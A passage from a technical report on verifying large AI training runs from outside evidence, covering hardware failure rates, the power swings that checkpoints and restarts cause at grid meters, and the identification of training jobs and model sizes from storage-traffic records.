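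Two accounts from 2026 cover larger systems at Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 processors had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 95 to 97 per cent of its time was effective. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 processors, but they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, present a mathematical model that Meta uses to plan clusters. Their assumed failure rates imply a fault about every 31 minutes on 73,728 processors.

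The table converts these figures to a common scale, using eight processors per server (except in the planning model) and 30-day months for ByteDance. It excludes ByteDance's restarts for code or data changes. The research cluster values are for a job that occupies the whole cluster.

| Run or cluster | Processors | Time between interruptions | Same rate with 100,000 processors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
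| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,192 | 10 hours | 49 minutes | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | 13.9 hours | 80 minutes | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 | 7.7 hours | 44 minutes | Wan and colleagues |
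| Meta, recurring job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, planning model | 73,728 | 31 minutes | 23 minutes | Quirk and colleagues |
| Meta, largest scale | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |

At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 100,000 processors would have a failure every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate that Lablup cites from other researchers. Thirty minutes is a reasonable central value, but the range is 18 to 80 minutes.

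Some of Meta's figures support the expectation that the interval between interruptions lengthens as hardware matures. Interruptions per server fell by about 40 per cent between the Llama 3 run and the recurring job. Faults in the processors' computing parts fell to roughly an eighth of their former rate after Meta fixed specific problems and removed malfunctioning processors more aggressively. But devices on the servers' internal data connections, which had caused a negligible number of interruptions before, caused 18 per cent in the recurring job, partly because of a firmware bug in the storage drives.

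New hardware can also undo the gains. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100 processors had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Quirk and colleagues assume a failure rate per processor about a third higher than Llama 3's, so Meta is not planning on its next clusters being more reliable. The 18-minute figure implies 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate of the recurring job. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their 100,000-processor cluster spans several buildings and has a larger network, which may contribute.

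At that scale, restarts would take up more of the schedule than training. If every failure stops the job for ten of the 18 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time remains for training. The true share would be lower, because this leaves out repeated work. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes another recovery method, says that jobs of this size commonly write durable checkpoints every 100 steps. With 20-second steps, that is one every 33 minutes. If failures are independent, only about one in six stretches of training would last that long, so a job that relied on those checkpoints alone would lose most of its work.

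Quirk and colleagues assume much more frequent saves, every 250 seconds, with one minute to detect a fault and six to restart. In their model, just under 69 per cent of the cluster's processor time is productive, after allowing for idle spare servers. Figures like these explain the interest in methods that restart only the affected replica.

Lockwood quotes Google's statement that the share of time its largest training job spent on productive work rose from 85 to 97 per cent with the first Gemini models, even though they used far more hardware than their predecessors. Faster recovery can make up for more frequent failures until restarting takes nearly as long as the time between failures.

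### The chance of a day without an interruption

How strongly a day without a restart counts against training depends on how often such days occur during training. If failures are independent and equally likely at any moment, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is exp(−λ), where λ is the daily average. For Llama 3, λ is 419/54 = 7.76, and exp(−7.76) is about 0.04 per cent, or one day in roughly 2,300. At the same rate per processor, a job on 4,096 processors would have no failures on 14 per cent of days. A job on 1,024 would have none on 62 per cent of days, so at that size a day without a restart is almost no evidence against training.

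Better hardware would not change the result much at Llama 3's scale. At the recurring job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, λ would be 4.7 and the chance of a day without interruptions would still be only 0.9 per cent.

The assumption of independence matters more. ByteDance assumes that servers fail independently of one another at any given moment when it decides how many standby servers to keep, because failures usually affect one server and several rarely fail at once. A verifier also needs to know whether failures are spread evenly over time, and Meta's records show that they are not. The failure rate of its larger research cluster moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day during the study. The paper gives these figures per server, but they make sense only per 1,000 servers. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in one period, and bad network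 links on a few servers caused a spike in another.

Individual servers can also fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues call them lemon nodes, and in the larger cluster they made up 1.2 per cent of the hardware but affected 13 per cent of daily jobs. Detecting and removing them reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more processors from 14 to 4 per cent. If the operator doesn't detect a lemon node, the restarted job may run on it and fail again. One job on 1,024 processors restarted 35 times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers. In Lablup's smaller cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

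Clustering makes days without interruptions more common, because the same number of interruptions falls on fewer occasions. If Llama 3's interruptions had come in independent groups of three on average, each lasting no more than a few hours, there would have been 2.6 groups a day. The chance of a day with none would then be 7.5 per cent, almost 180 times the Poisson figure. With groups of ten, it would be 46 per cent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives only totals for the 54 days, so it does not show which of these cases is closest.

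A longer observation period removes most of this uncertainty. Even if faults come in groups of ten, the chance of seven days in a row without a restart is about 0.4 per cent, and with groups of three it is negligible. A week without a restart would be strong evidence against a single conventional synchronous run on 16,384 processors. It would not rule out several smaller jobs on the same hardware, or a large run whose software keeps healthy replicas working while it repairs a failed one.

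## Cluster-wide stalls in the power record

Meta reported power swings of tens of megawatts for Llama 3. These could happen, for example, when all the processors were waiting for a data exchange or a checkpoint, or when the whole job was starting up or shutting down. Meta said the swings stretched the limits of the power grid, but it did not publish a power trace or say how much each cause contributed.

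These causes keep power low for very different lengths of time. The exchange at the end of a training step takes about a second or less in most published models. A blocking save takes seconds to minutes, and a fault restart (a shutdown followed by a start-up) takes minutes or longer. The duration largely determines which meters can record the dip.

### Why power falls when processors wait

A chip uses most of its power for arithmetic, so its draw can fall from near the rated maximum almost to the idle level while it waits for data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows this rise and fall in readings from racks of H100 servers in a large production job. The team notes that power drops because calculations end, not because data exchange begins. A verifier who compares meter readings with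 the job's communication log should therefore expect small differences in timing.

Dips in one customer's power demand normally disappear in the combined demand of many customers. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that the peak on a residential power line is 30 to 70 per cent below the sum of the households' individual peaks, because appliances switch on and off at different moments. In synchronous training, the processors' power demand dips at the same time, so the dips add up.

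Estimates of how far power falls during a stall vary. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives an almost instantaneous 80 per cent drop for an H100, and a calculated fall from 35 to 7 megawatts for a job on 50,000 processors. It cites Llama 3 as a job of this size, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, for which the same assumptions give a fall of about 9 megawatts. The calculation counts 700 watts per processor and nothing for the rest of the server, so the real swing could have been larger. Even so, Meta's "tens of megawatts" is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

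Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a much smaller average reduction of 30 per cent during synchronization, based on earlier profiling studies. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, show three types of trace from AI training. In one, power alternates between 50 and 100 per cent of rated load once a second. They also cite reports of swings between 10 and 100 per cent.

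Software explains part of this range, because a job that exchanges data while it is calculating has less idle time. The range also depends on where power is measured. Choukse and colleagues attribute just over half of a newer server's provisioned power to its AI processors, and Krajacic and colleagues attribute 60 to 90 per cent of a data center's consumption to its servers. If only the processors' draw changed, an 80 per cent drop at the chip would lower the whole site's consumption by roughly 24 to 36 per cent. Unrelated jobs in the same building would reduce the percentage further, but the drop in megawatts would stay the same.

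### Three time scales

Choukse and colleagues describe power dips that occur from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. Most of the variation in their trace lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Ko and Zhu's model uses 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, with computation occupying 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. In a one-second cycle, power would therefore be low for 0.2 to 0.45 seconds. Detectors such as the one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) look for this iteration cadence.

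Large jobs can take much longer per step. Scher and Thiergart estimated 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3, and Meta's tests on up to 100,000 processors had steps of about 20 seconds. Jensen and colleagues, who used the trace from Choukse and colleagues to test their own equipment, found that the largest dips in the trace were about 22 seconds apart. Neither paper identifies the cause. Hardly any operator saves a checkpoint every 22 seconds, so a long training step with faster swings inside it is a more likely explanation. A verifier who assumed that every step takes about a second could easily mistake such dips for checkpoints.

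During a blocking save, the processors also fall to nearly idle power, but they stay there longer. The storage speeds and training records discussed earlier imply pauses of about 6 seconds to 3 minutes. The published power traces do not mark which dips were checkpoints, so they provide no direct measurement of how far power falls during a checkpoint in a large run, or for how long.

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) offers a model instead. If a cluster draws power *P* and keeps a fraction κ of it during the save, the drop is

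(1 − κ) × *P*

If a 100-megawatt cluster's power draw fell to 20 per cent during a stall, it would drop by 80 megawatts and then rise steeply again. In the proposed scheme, the data center tells the grid operator in advance when each checkpoint is due, with a tolerance on either side. The schedule is meant for planning electricity supply, but a verifier could also check it against the meter. Asynchronous saving would make that check much harder, because its pauses can be as short as an ordinary exchange between processors.

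Fault restarts cause the longest stalls. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites up to 1,000 seconds just for re-establishing communication among 2,048 processors. Loading the saved state takes tens of seconds more and can't begin until the network is ready. Meta's newer software reconnects the processors far more quickly, but detecting the fault and replacing the server still take time.

| Event | How long power stays low | How often it occurs | Source of the figures |
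|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at the end of a step | 0.2 to 0.45 seconds in models with one-second steps | Every step, from about 1 to 20 seconds apart | Power traces and models based on them |
| Blocking save | About 6 seconds to 3 minutes | Every few minutes to every two hours or more | Storage speeds and training records |
| Fault restart | Usually several minutes, but hours if the fault is hard to find | Every 3.1 hours for Llama 3, and every 18 to 80 minutes with 100,000 processors | Operators' failure records |

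Jensen and colleagues say that checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalled exchanges together cause large drops every few minutes, often unpredictably. That is plausible for a very large job, but the statement includes no separate count for each cause.

### From the chip to the utility meter

In the design that Jensen and colleagues describe, electricity arrives from the utility at 13,800 volts. It passes through a substation on the site, then through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS units, which contain batteries for outages) and distribution units to the racks. Power supplies and regulators there reduce the voltage to about one volt for the chips. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, distinguishes four measurement points along this path: the computing equipment (through its own records), the rack, the main switchboard, and the point of interconnection, where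 the site joins the grid.

A dip in the chips' power draw reaches the grid connection almost unchanged. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the incoming current steady for one or two cycles of the alternating current. The site's total power therefore can't change over periods much shorter than about 50 milliseconds, according to Cheerla. All three kinds of dip last longer than that. Conventional UPS units do not smooth drops that last for seconds, and Bashir and colleagues say that the same step change reaches the distribution units, the substation and the point of interconnection. An operator can prevent this with extra energy storage, such as the rack batteries in EasyRider.

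Each measuring point has a different owner. Software on the server reads the chip's power counters. In a cloud service, that software often belongs to the customer, because the provider gives customers direct access to the processors. The data center operator controls the rack meters. The main switchboard belongs to the building's owner, who may be a developer leasing the building to the company that runs the servers. Beyond the point of interconnection, the utility or transmission company owns the instruments.

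Those outside instruments range from very fast to very slow. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current on transmission lines, commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has called on transmission owners to install disturbance recorders at large computing sites. By contrast, utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and Bashir and colleagues say that much of the grid's routine monitoring works on scales of minutes to hours.

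Averaging over such intervals hides short dips. If power falls by a fraction *d* for a time *t*, the average over a window of length *W* falls by

*d* × *t*/*W*

An 80 per cent drop in power that lasts 10 seconds lowers a 15-minute average by 0.8 × 10/900, or 0.9 per cent. A 15-minute outage lowers a reading by the full 80 per cent if it fills the whole window. If it begins halfway through a window, it lowers two successive readings by 40 per cent each. The table gives the largest reduction that one 80 per cent drop can cause in a single reading.

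| Length of the drop | 1-minute average | 5-minute average | 15-minute average | 1-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 16% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 80% | 53% | 13% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A reduction of 0.9 per cent would be hard to notice. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because the processors slowed in the midday heat. Regular saves are even harder to find in averages. If every 15-minute window contains one 10-second pause, all readings are 0.9 per cent lower and none stands out. The dips at the end of each step disappear completely for the same reason.

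A billing or scheduling meter can therefore record a fault restart of several minutes, but not an ordinary checkpoint. A meter that takes one reading a second, at the rack, the switchboard or the point of interconnection, can record blocking saves and restarts. Tracking a pattern that repeats every second requires more than two readings per second, which phasor measurement units and the chips' own counters easily provide. Faster recorders exist mainly at transmission level, so a site that connects to a local distribution line may have only slow ones.

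Even with fast data, people may not recognise the pattern. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) notes that control rooms display each substation separately. A training job spread over three campuses would appear as three unrelated fluctuations, so the paper proposes an index of how closely the substations' loads move together.

### What grid operators have recorded

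Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers and other large computing loads behave on the grid and catalogued 19 entries based on field measurements. None of those entries lists a checkpoint or a fault restart as the cause.

The clearest record of a repeating workload comes from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. A year of phasor measurements contained a swing at about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for grid instability. Further analysis showed that the computing load was rising and falling. The rate is typical of training steps and far too fast for checkpoints or restarts, though Cheerla doesn't say which computation was running. Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz, and add that measurements from the next generation of sites are not yet public.

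Other oscillations near data centers had electrical causes, so not every oscillation is a sign of training. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner traced it to the input stage of its UPS units. At a Meta facility in 2017, interaction between power supplies and the building's wiring produced oscillations at 49 and 71 hertz.

In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts in Florida spread across the eastern North American grid. Jensen and colleagues describe its source as an oscillating load, but Choukse and colleagues identify it as a malfunctioning power plant. The incident did not involve a data center, so it is evidence only that a regular power swing of this size can travel a long way.

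The largest events in Cheerla's catalogue are sudden losses of load. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a transmission line, and in July 2026 about 3,800 megawatts did so. Grid disturbances caused these drops in consumption, whereas the drop in a checkpoint or restart starts inside the data center.

The lack of recorded checkpoints is weak evidence that none affected the grid. Most of the catalogue's entries begin with a power-line fault because the engineers were investigating those faults. The Texas grid operator's series covers only events of at least 100 megawatts. Under Jensen and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 processors stopping together would reduce demand by only 56 megawatts. An operator would have little reason to report a dip of that size if demand fully recovered 20 seconds later.

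Even if somebody did investigate, data from the recorder at the point of interconnection might not be enough to identify the cause. Albustami and colleagues, who name a pause in training as one possible reason for a sudden drop in load, prove this for a simple case. In their model, a facility's current is proportional to the share of its equipment connected to the grid, multiplied by the equipment's demand for power. Voltage and current are exactly the same with 80 per cent of the equipment connected at full demand as with all of it connected at 80 per cent demand, so no analysis of those two measurements can distinguish a partial switch to backup supply from a drop in computing.

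A disconnection and a drop in computing can differ in their first moments, because protective equipment cuts off current very quickly, while a change in computing first has to pass through the power supplies' capacitors and controls. A recorder can detect the difference if it is fast enough and the drop is large compared with the measurement noise. In simulated facilities, Albustami and colleagues also found that more than 99 per cent of the current remaining after a complete disconnection was reactive, meaning that it delivered no net energy, compared with 28 to 45 per cent after a drop in computing. Partial disconnections left reactive shares of 14 and 40 per cent, so this test works only when the whole site disconnects.

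Their solution is to collect data on computing demand from each part of the facility. A verifier with a meter inside the building can more simply compare the rack readings with the reading at the point of interconnection. Both fall during a checkpoint or restart. When a site switches to battery power, the servers keep running, so the rack readings stay level and only the interconnection reading falls. A switch to backup also normally follows a voltage disturbance that the grid's instruments record. Duration alone would not distinguish a switch to backup from a fault restart, because sites have taken from less than a minute to several hours to reconnect, and most fault restarts fall within that range.

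New rules may lead to better power records. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits swings in a site's power at the point of connection to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz. Checking compliance requires more than ten readings a second. Krajacic and colleagues give a formula for the main frequency component of a square wave, which can be used to estimate which jobs would exceed the limit. If power is high for 70 per cent of each step, a swing of 28 megawatts has a main component of about 14 megawatts. At the same power per processor, a job with perfectly regular steps would reach 10 megawatts with about 35,000 processors. Real steps vary in length, which spreads the swing over neighbouring frequencies and lowers the peak. Checkpoints several minutes apart repeat too slowly to fall within the limit's frequency range, but a recorder used to check compliance would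 capture them too.

### Measuring from outside the site

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider how a verifier could use electricity records to search for undeclared data centers. They expect such a site to have a high, continuous and nearly flat load, with little difference between day and night. Averaged utility records would show this pattern even if the site's power dipped deeply and often.

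An observer can infer a site's size from a flat load, but very little about its use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, probably an undercount, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. At 1 megawatt, a computing site resembles a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and at 100 kilowatts it is one of millions of similar commercial customers.

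Second-by-second records could narrow the candidates, since few of these customers stop and start thousands of machines together. But a verifier would have to get the records from the utility, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider relying on its cooperation a serious limitation when a state is trying to hide a site. A utility under that state's control could withhold or alter the records.

Observing the grid from a distance is unlikely to replace them. When data centers in Virginia shed 3,800 megawatts in July 2026, the grid's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, less than a tenth of a hertz above normal. At that ratio, the 28-megawatt dip in the example from Jensen and colleagues would change the frequency by less than a thousandth of a hertz. A shift of a few hundredths would require a site of a gigawatt or more to drop most of its load at once.

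A site with its own generators can avoid the utility altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten call this concealment relatively straightforward at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make it look normal. But Jensen and colleagues say that a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, so it would need one and a half to three minutes to follow a 28-megawatt drop that the processors complete almost instantly. Without a large grid to absorb the difference, the operator would probably have to install batteries or keep the processors artificially busy.

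Koopmanschap and Barten are much more optimistic about sites that a verifier already knows, where they expect inspectors to have physical access and to combine power and network measurements with cameras, controls on the chips and re-runs of declared work. A meter at the main switchboard or in the racks would then record stalls and restarts whether the electricity came from the grid or from the operator's own turbines.

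## Identifying training jobs from storage traffic

None of the field measurements in Cheerla's catalogue links a power dip to a checkpoint, but Lockwood has identified hundreds of training jobs from VAST Data's storage records. A meter on a storage network would give a verifier roughly the same data.

Lockwood has published two analyses of different data. The first, from October 2025, describes 40 training runs. *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, a 2026 talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory, covers 931 jobs. The two are easy to confuse because the talk's abstract still includes the figures for the 40 earlier runs.

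| | October 2025 | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 40 | 931 |
| Clusters | 18 | 22, at four cloud providers |
| Checkpoints | More than 85,000 | Not given |
| Parameters per model | 45 billion to over 1 trillion | 36 billion to 1.3 trillion |
| Checkpoint interval | 40 minutes in the one example | Median of 10 minutes |
| Checkpoint overlap | Median under 10% in almost every run | Median of 10.8% across jobs |

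Overlap stayed below 10 per cent in nearly all of the earlier runs but exceeded 10 per cent in more than half of the later jobs. Lockwood does not explain the change, which may only reflect a different selection of jobs.

### From write peaks to training jobs

For the 2026 analysis, Lockwood searched only clusters with more than 1,024 processors whose purpose he already knew to be training. The procedure has three steps:

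1. Find moments when write bandwidth and the amount of stored data both rise sharply. A new checkpoint raises both, whereas a program that overwrites its old files raises only the bandwidth.
2. Group successive peaks into a run if their spacing stays within a factor of 1.5, and filter out noise.
3. Join runs into one job if their spacings are within a factor of 2 and no break between them lasts seven days or more.

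Joining runs in this way accounts for faults. If a job that saves every 10 minutes stops for 40 minutes after a fault, the long gap ends one run, and a new one begins when training resumes. Saves are equally spaced in both runs, so the procedure counts them as one job.

The total of 931 is approximate because the rules can also split one job or merge two. In the training that Lablup recorded, the median interval went from 2.23 hours to 3.32 and then to 1.36 as the developers moved to longer training texts. The rules would keep the first two stages together, since the interval changed by a factor of 1.49, but would count the last stage as a new job, since it then changed by a factor of 2.4. Two unrelated jobs on the same cluster would merge if they saved at a similar rate and ran less than a week apart.

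Deleting old checkpoints can make training runs harder to detect from the volume of stored data. In Lablup's study, stored data grew by about 510 terabytes over 55 days, but 523 saves of 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes each would have added about 650 to 680, so the operator must have deleted at least a fifth of what it saved. If it had deleted one checkpoint while writing the next, the stored volume would have barely changed, and a search for simultaneous peaks could have missed the saves.

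Lockwood kept only jobs with a single user or customer and periodic checkpoint drains, so the 931 jobs can't show how often training produces regular bursts. This selection would have excluded training jobs with irregular or faint writes, and he had no list of the customers' actual jobs to count how many he missed. He also did not test the procedure on clusters used for inference or scientific simulation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. How well it would work against an operator trying to hide a job is also unknown. The analysis does show that ordinary storage records are detailed enough to time the checkpoints of many large commercial jobs without help from the people running them.

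### Writes, reads and the choice of interval

A job at both 2026 medians would write for about 65 seconds every 10 minutes. In the middle half of the jobs, the drain took up between 4.8 and 22.2 per cent of the interval, which leaves long gaps between bursts. It took up more than half of the interval in 39 jobs, and the maximum was 86 per cent. At that maximum, a 10-minute interval would have a gap of only 84 seconds.

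Lockwood could not explain 63 per cent of the variation in checkpoint intervals from the records. The number of processors, which largely determines how often a job fails, accounted for 2 per cent, and the size of the model for 8. The best predictor, at 16 per cent, was which cluster ran the job, perhaps because of its hardware, its users or their policies. Under the Young/Daly rule, jobs on larger clusters should save more often, but Lockwood concludes that users seem to choose their intervals arbitrarily. A verifier therefore can't calculate the interval in advance and has to infer it from the traffic.

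ByteDance's records support the same conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, collected traces of 30,000 training jobs over 90 days and examined five large ones in detail. They recorded events in both the training software and the storage system, so they knew which traffic belonged to a checkpoint. The five jobs saved checkpoints every 200 or 500 steps. Given the length of their steps, the intervals ranged from 28 minutes to almost two hours, far longer than Lockwood's median. Each save took between 0.8 and 4.5 per cent of the interval.

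Reads help identify the start of a job. Lockwood lined up 733 restarts and rescaled time so that the checkpoint interval had the same length in each. Writes recurred at every interval, while reads formed one burst at the beginning, when the job loaded its saved state. Because he had selected the jobs by their writes, the regular writes are partly a result of the selection, but the read burst is not.

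He found no periodic reading of training data. One reason is that software can copy the data to drives inside the servers before training starts. In Lablup's run, each server similarly loaded about 200 gigabytes into memory over about 25 minutes, and storage traffic then fell to almost zero between saves.

Other jobs do read small amounts of data throughout training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calculates that its run read 64 binary megabytes from shared storage every 2.5 seconds, or about 27 megabytes per second. In ByteDance's five jobs, each server loaded roughly 10 to 50 megabytes per step, and steps took 8 to 19 seconds. Reads this small would probably be hard to distinguish from other traffic on a busy storage system, so it is not surprising that Lockwood's chart doesn't show them. A verifier should not treat steady small reads as evidence against training.

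Chen and colleagues also describe regular traffic from logits, the model's raw predictions, which developers sometimes save at every step for debugging. In the larger of the two text jobs, each server wrote 1.99 gigabytes of logits every 8.27 seconds and 7.03 gigabytes of checkpoint data every 200 steps. Over one checkpoint interval, the logits came to about 57 times the volume of the checkpoint, and each server also wrote them at a higher rate. Developers often leave logit saving off in stable runs, but when it is on, a search for the tallest traffic peaks would find the training steps and could miss the checkpoints.

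The other traffic comes from testing the model while it is still in training. ByteDance does this about every 1,000 steps on separate clusters, often in other data centers. One multimodal model (one that handles images or video as well as text) was tested about every five hours, and each test required 2.6 terabytes of checkpoint data from the training site. Someone measuring traffic between the two sites could detect this pattern without access to the training cluster's storage network.

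Read volumes at a restart vary widely. Lockwood expected modest reads because a few servers can fetch one copy of the checkpoint and pass it to the rest over the training network. In his data, 86 per cent of jobs wrote faster than they read. Each of ByteDance's servers read between 61 and 251 times as much at start-up as it had written in a save, because many servers needed the same pieces. Lablup's run averaged 151 gigabytes per second when reading and 40 when writing. The order of events, a read burst followed by regular writes, is a better sign of training than the relative size of the reads and writes.

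### Estimating the size of the model

Once a verifier knows the volume of a burst, the number of parameters follows from the 14 bytes that a typical checkpoint stores for each:

parameters = average write rate × duration / 14 bytes

Lockwood describes an 800-billion-parameter run that sent a checkpoint to global storage every 40 minutes. The median write took 3.6 minutes, an overlap of 9 per cent. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint is 11.2 terabytes. Writing that much in 3.6 minutes requires about 52 gigabytes per second, near the lower end of the 50 to 200 he found across all 40 runs.

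The figure of 800 billion is itself an estimate, so the example doesn't test the method. Lockwood grouped the checkpoints by size, took the center of each group as the size of one run's checkpoint, and divided by 14. He puts the systematic error at about 15 per cent in either direction, so the model probably had between 680 and 920 billion parameters. This range is narrow enough to tell a very large model from a medium one.

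Lablup's 102-billion-parameter model provides a test of the figure of 14 bytes per parameter. Lablup gives the total per checkpoint as 1,295 gigabytes, which corresponds to all 63 servers in the cluster, but only 60 took part in training and they would have written 1,233 gigabytes. Dividing the two totals by 14 bytes gives 92 and 88 billion parameters, which are 9 and 14 per cent too low. Both errors are within Lockwood's margin, but one model is weak evidence for that margin.

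The margin does not cover every way of saving a checkpoint. If the 11.2 terabytes came from software that stores only 10 bytes per parameter, the model would have 1.12 trillion parameters, 40 per cent more than the estimate. Partial saves like LayerCheck's would make individual bursts useless for this calculation.

### A training run at 30-second resolution

Lablup's study shows what a cluster operator can learn by combining storage traffic with data from the processors. The cluster had 504 of Nvidia's B200 processors in 63 servers, and the monitoring system took a reading every 30 seconds. Lablup labelled each moment with three rules, applied in this order:

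| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Saving | The servers together write more than 20 gigabytes per second |
| Loading | Processor use is below 50%, and the servers together read more than 2 gigabytes per second |
| Training | Everything else |

These rules divide a known training job into phases. They can't distinguish training from other work, because they would also label a cluster "training" if it were idle or answering users' requests. The rule for loading also needs processor readings, which a storage company doesn't have.

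The threshold for detecting saves suits this particular job. With 30-second averages, a burst must contain at least 600 gigabytes to exceed 20 gigabytes per second in any reading, however fast the write is. At 14 bytes per parameter, the rule would miss models below about 43 billion parameters. It would also miss Lablup's own checkpoints if the software spread each one evenly over more than about a minute. A verifier would have to set the threshold for each cluster, or look at the volume and regularity of writes instead.

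During stable training, processor use stayed above 99 per cent, with a short dip every 2 hours and 13 minutes that coincided exactly with a burst of writes. Many of the bursts were shorter than the time between readings, so Lablup estimated their length statistically. A burst of length δ touches an average of 1 + δ/30 readings. In the longest stage of training, the average was 1.60, which gives

δ = 30 × (1.60 − 1) = 18 seconds

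If each save moved 1,233 gigabytes in that time, the true rate was about 68 gigabytes per second, well above the recorded average of 40. Even readings 30 seconds apart can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how long a burst lasts.

Lablup also used the storage records to measure the work lost in failures. For 23 training sessions that ended abnormally, it calculated the time between the last write burst and the end of the session. The average loss was 0.98 hours and the total was 22.6 hours, or 1.7 per cent of the training time recorded. The average is close to the 1.1 hours expected if failures happen at random moments and saves are 2.23 hours apart. The job then had to load its state and data, which took a median of 31 minutes in the 20 restarts Lablup could measure.

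Many attempted restarts never led to training. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand did. The median interval between automatic retries was 11 minutes, and one series failed 30 times in a row. A verifier might therefore see a series of failed starts before checkpoint writes resume. A software change can also make reads look quite different. Early in the project, small scattered requests overloaded the storage system, so starting a session took more than eight hours. After the engineers reorganised the files and adjusted the storage, it took less than eight minutes.

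The study is not fully independent of Lockwood's work, because VAST supplied the storage and took part in the project. Contracts prevent Lablup from releasing the raw data. But the write volume measured on the servers matched the amount the storage system received, so the volumes don't depend on VAST's instruments alone.

### Finding a period in noisy traffic

Supercomputer centers had reason to look for regular bursts in storage traffic long before anyone proposed AI verification. A center that knows when each job will write can keep several jobs from writing at the same time and overloading the storage system. The centers' methods can help a verifier who has traffic records but no list of jobs.

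Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques*, present a program called FTIO. It treats bandwidth over time as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to break it down into regular waves of different frequencies. When bursts arrive every 10 minutes, the wave that repeats every 10 minutes has much more power than the others. For each frequency, FTIO calculates how far its power *p* lies above the average power *p̄*, in units of the standard deviation σ:

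*z* = (*p* − *p̄*)/σ

A frequency is a candidate if its *z* is at least 3 and at least 80 per cent of the highest *z*. If there is one candidate, the traffic is very probably periodic. If there are two, FTIO selects the stronger and reports less confidence. If there are none, or more than two, the traffic probably has no regular period. FTIO ignores any candidate at twice the frequency of another, because a series of short bursts produces such frequencies.

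To test FTIO, Tarraf and colleagues combined real write bursts with artificial gaps. When the gaps were equal, FTIO's error in estimating the period was below 1 per cent. When the processes in a job started writing at different times, the mean error rose to as much as 11 per cent. When the gaps varied, the median error was at most 5.5 per cent as long as their standard deviation stayed within half of the average gap. With more variation, the median error rose to as much as 33 per cent. Lablup's intervals in the longest stage had a median of 133.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes, or 4 per cent of the median, so FTIO should find such a period easily.

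Interruptions are a bigger problem. A restart shifts all later saves relative to the earlier ones, which blurs the frequency FTIO is meant to detect. The method also needs many repetitions, because a record of 20 intervals can separate only periods that differ by at least about 5 per cent. Twenty intervals take 3.3 hours at Lockwood's median but nearly 45 hours at Lablup's. Llama 3's training run had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average, so for a similar run a verifier would often have to analyse the stretches between restarts separately. Restarts affect Lockwood's procedure less because it compares neighbouring gaps.

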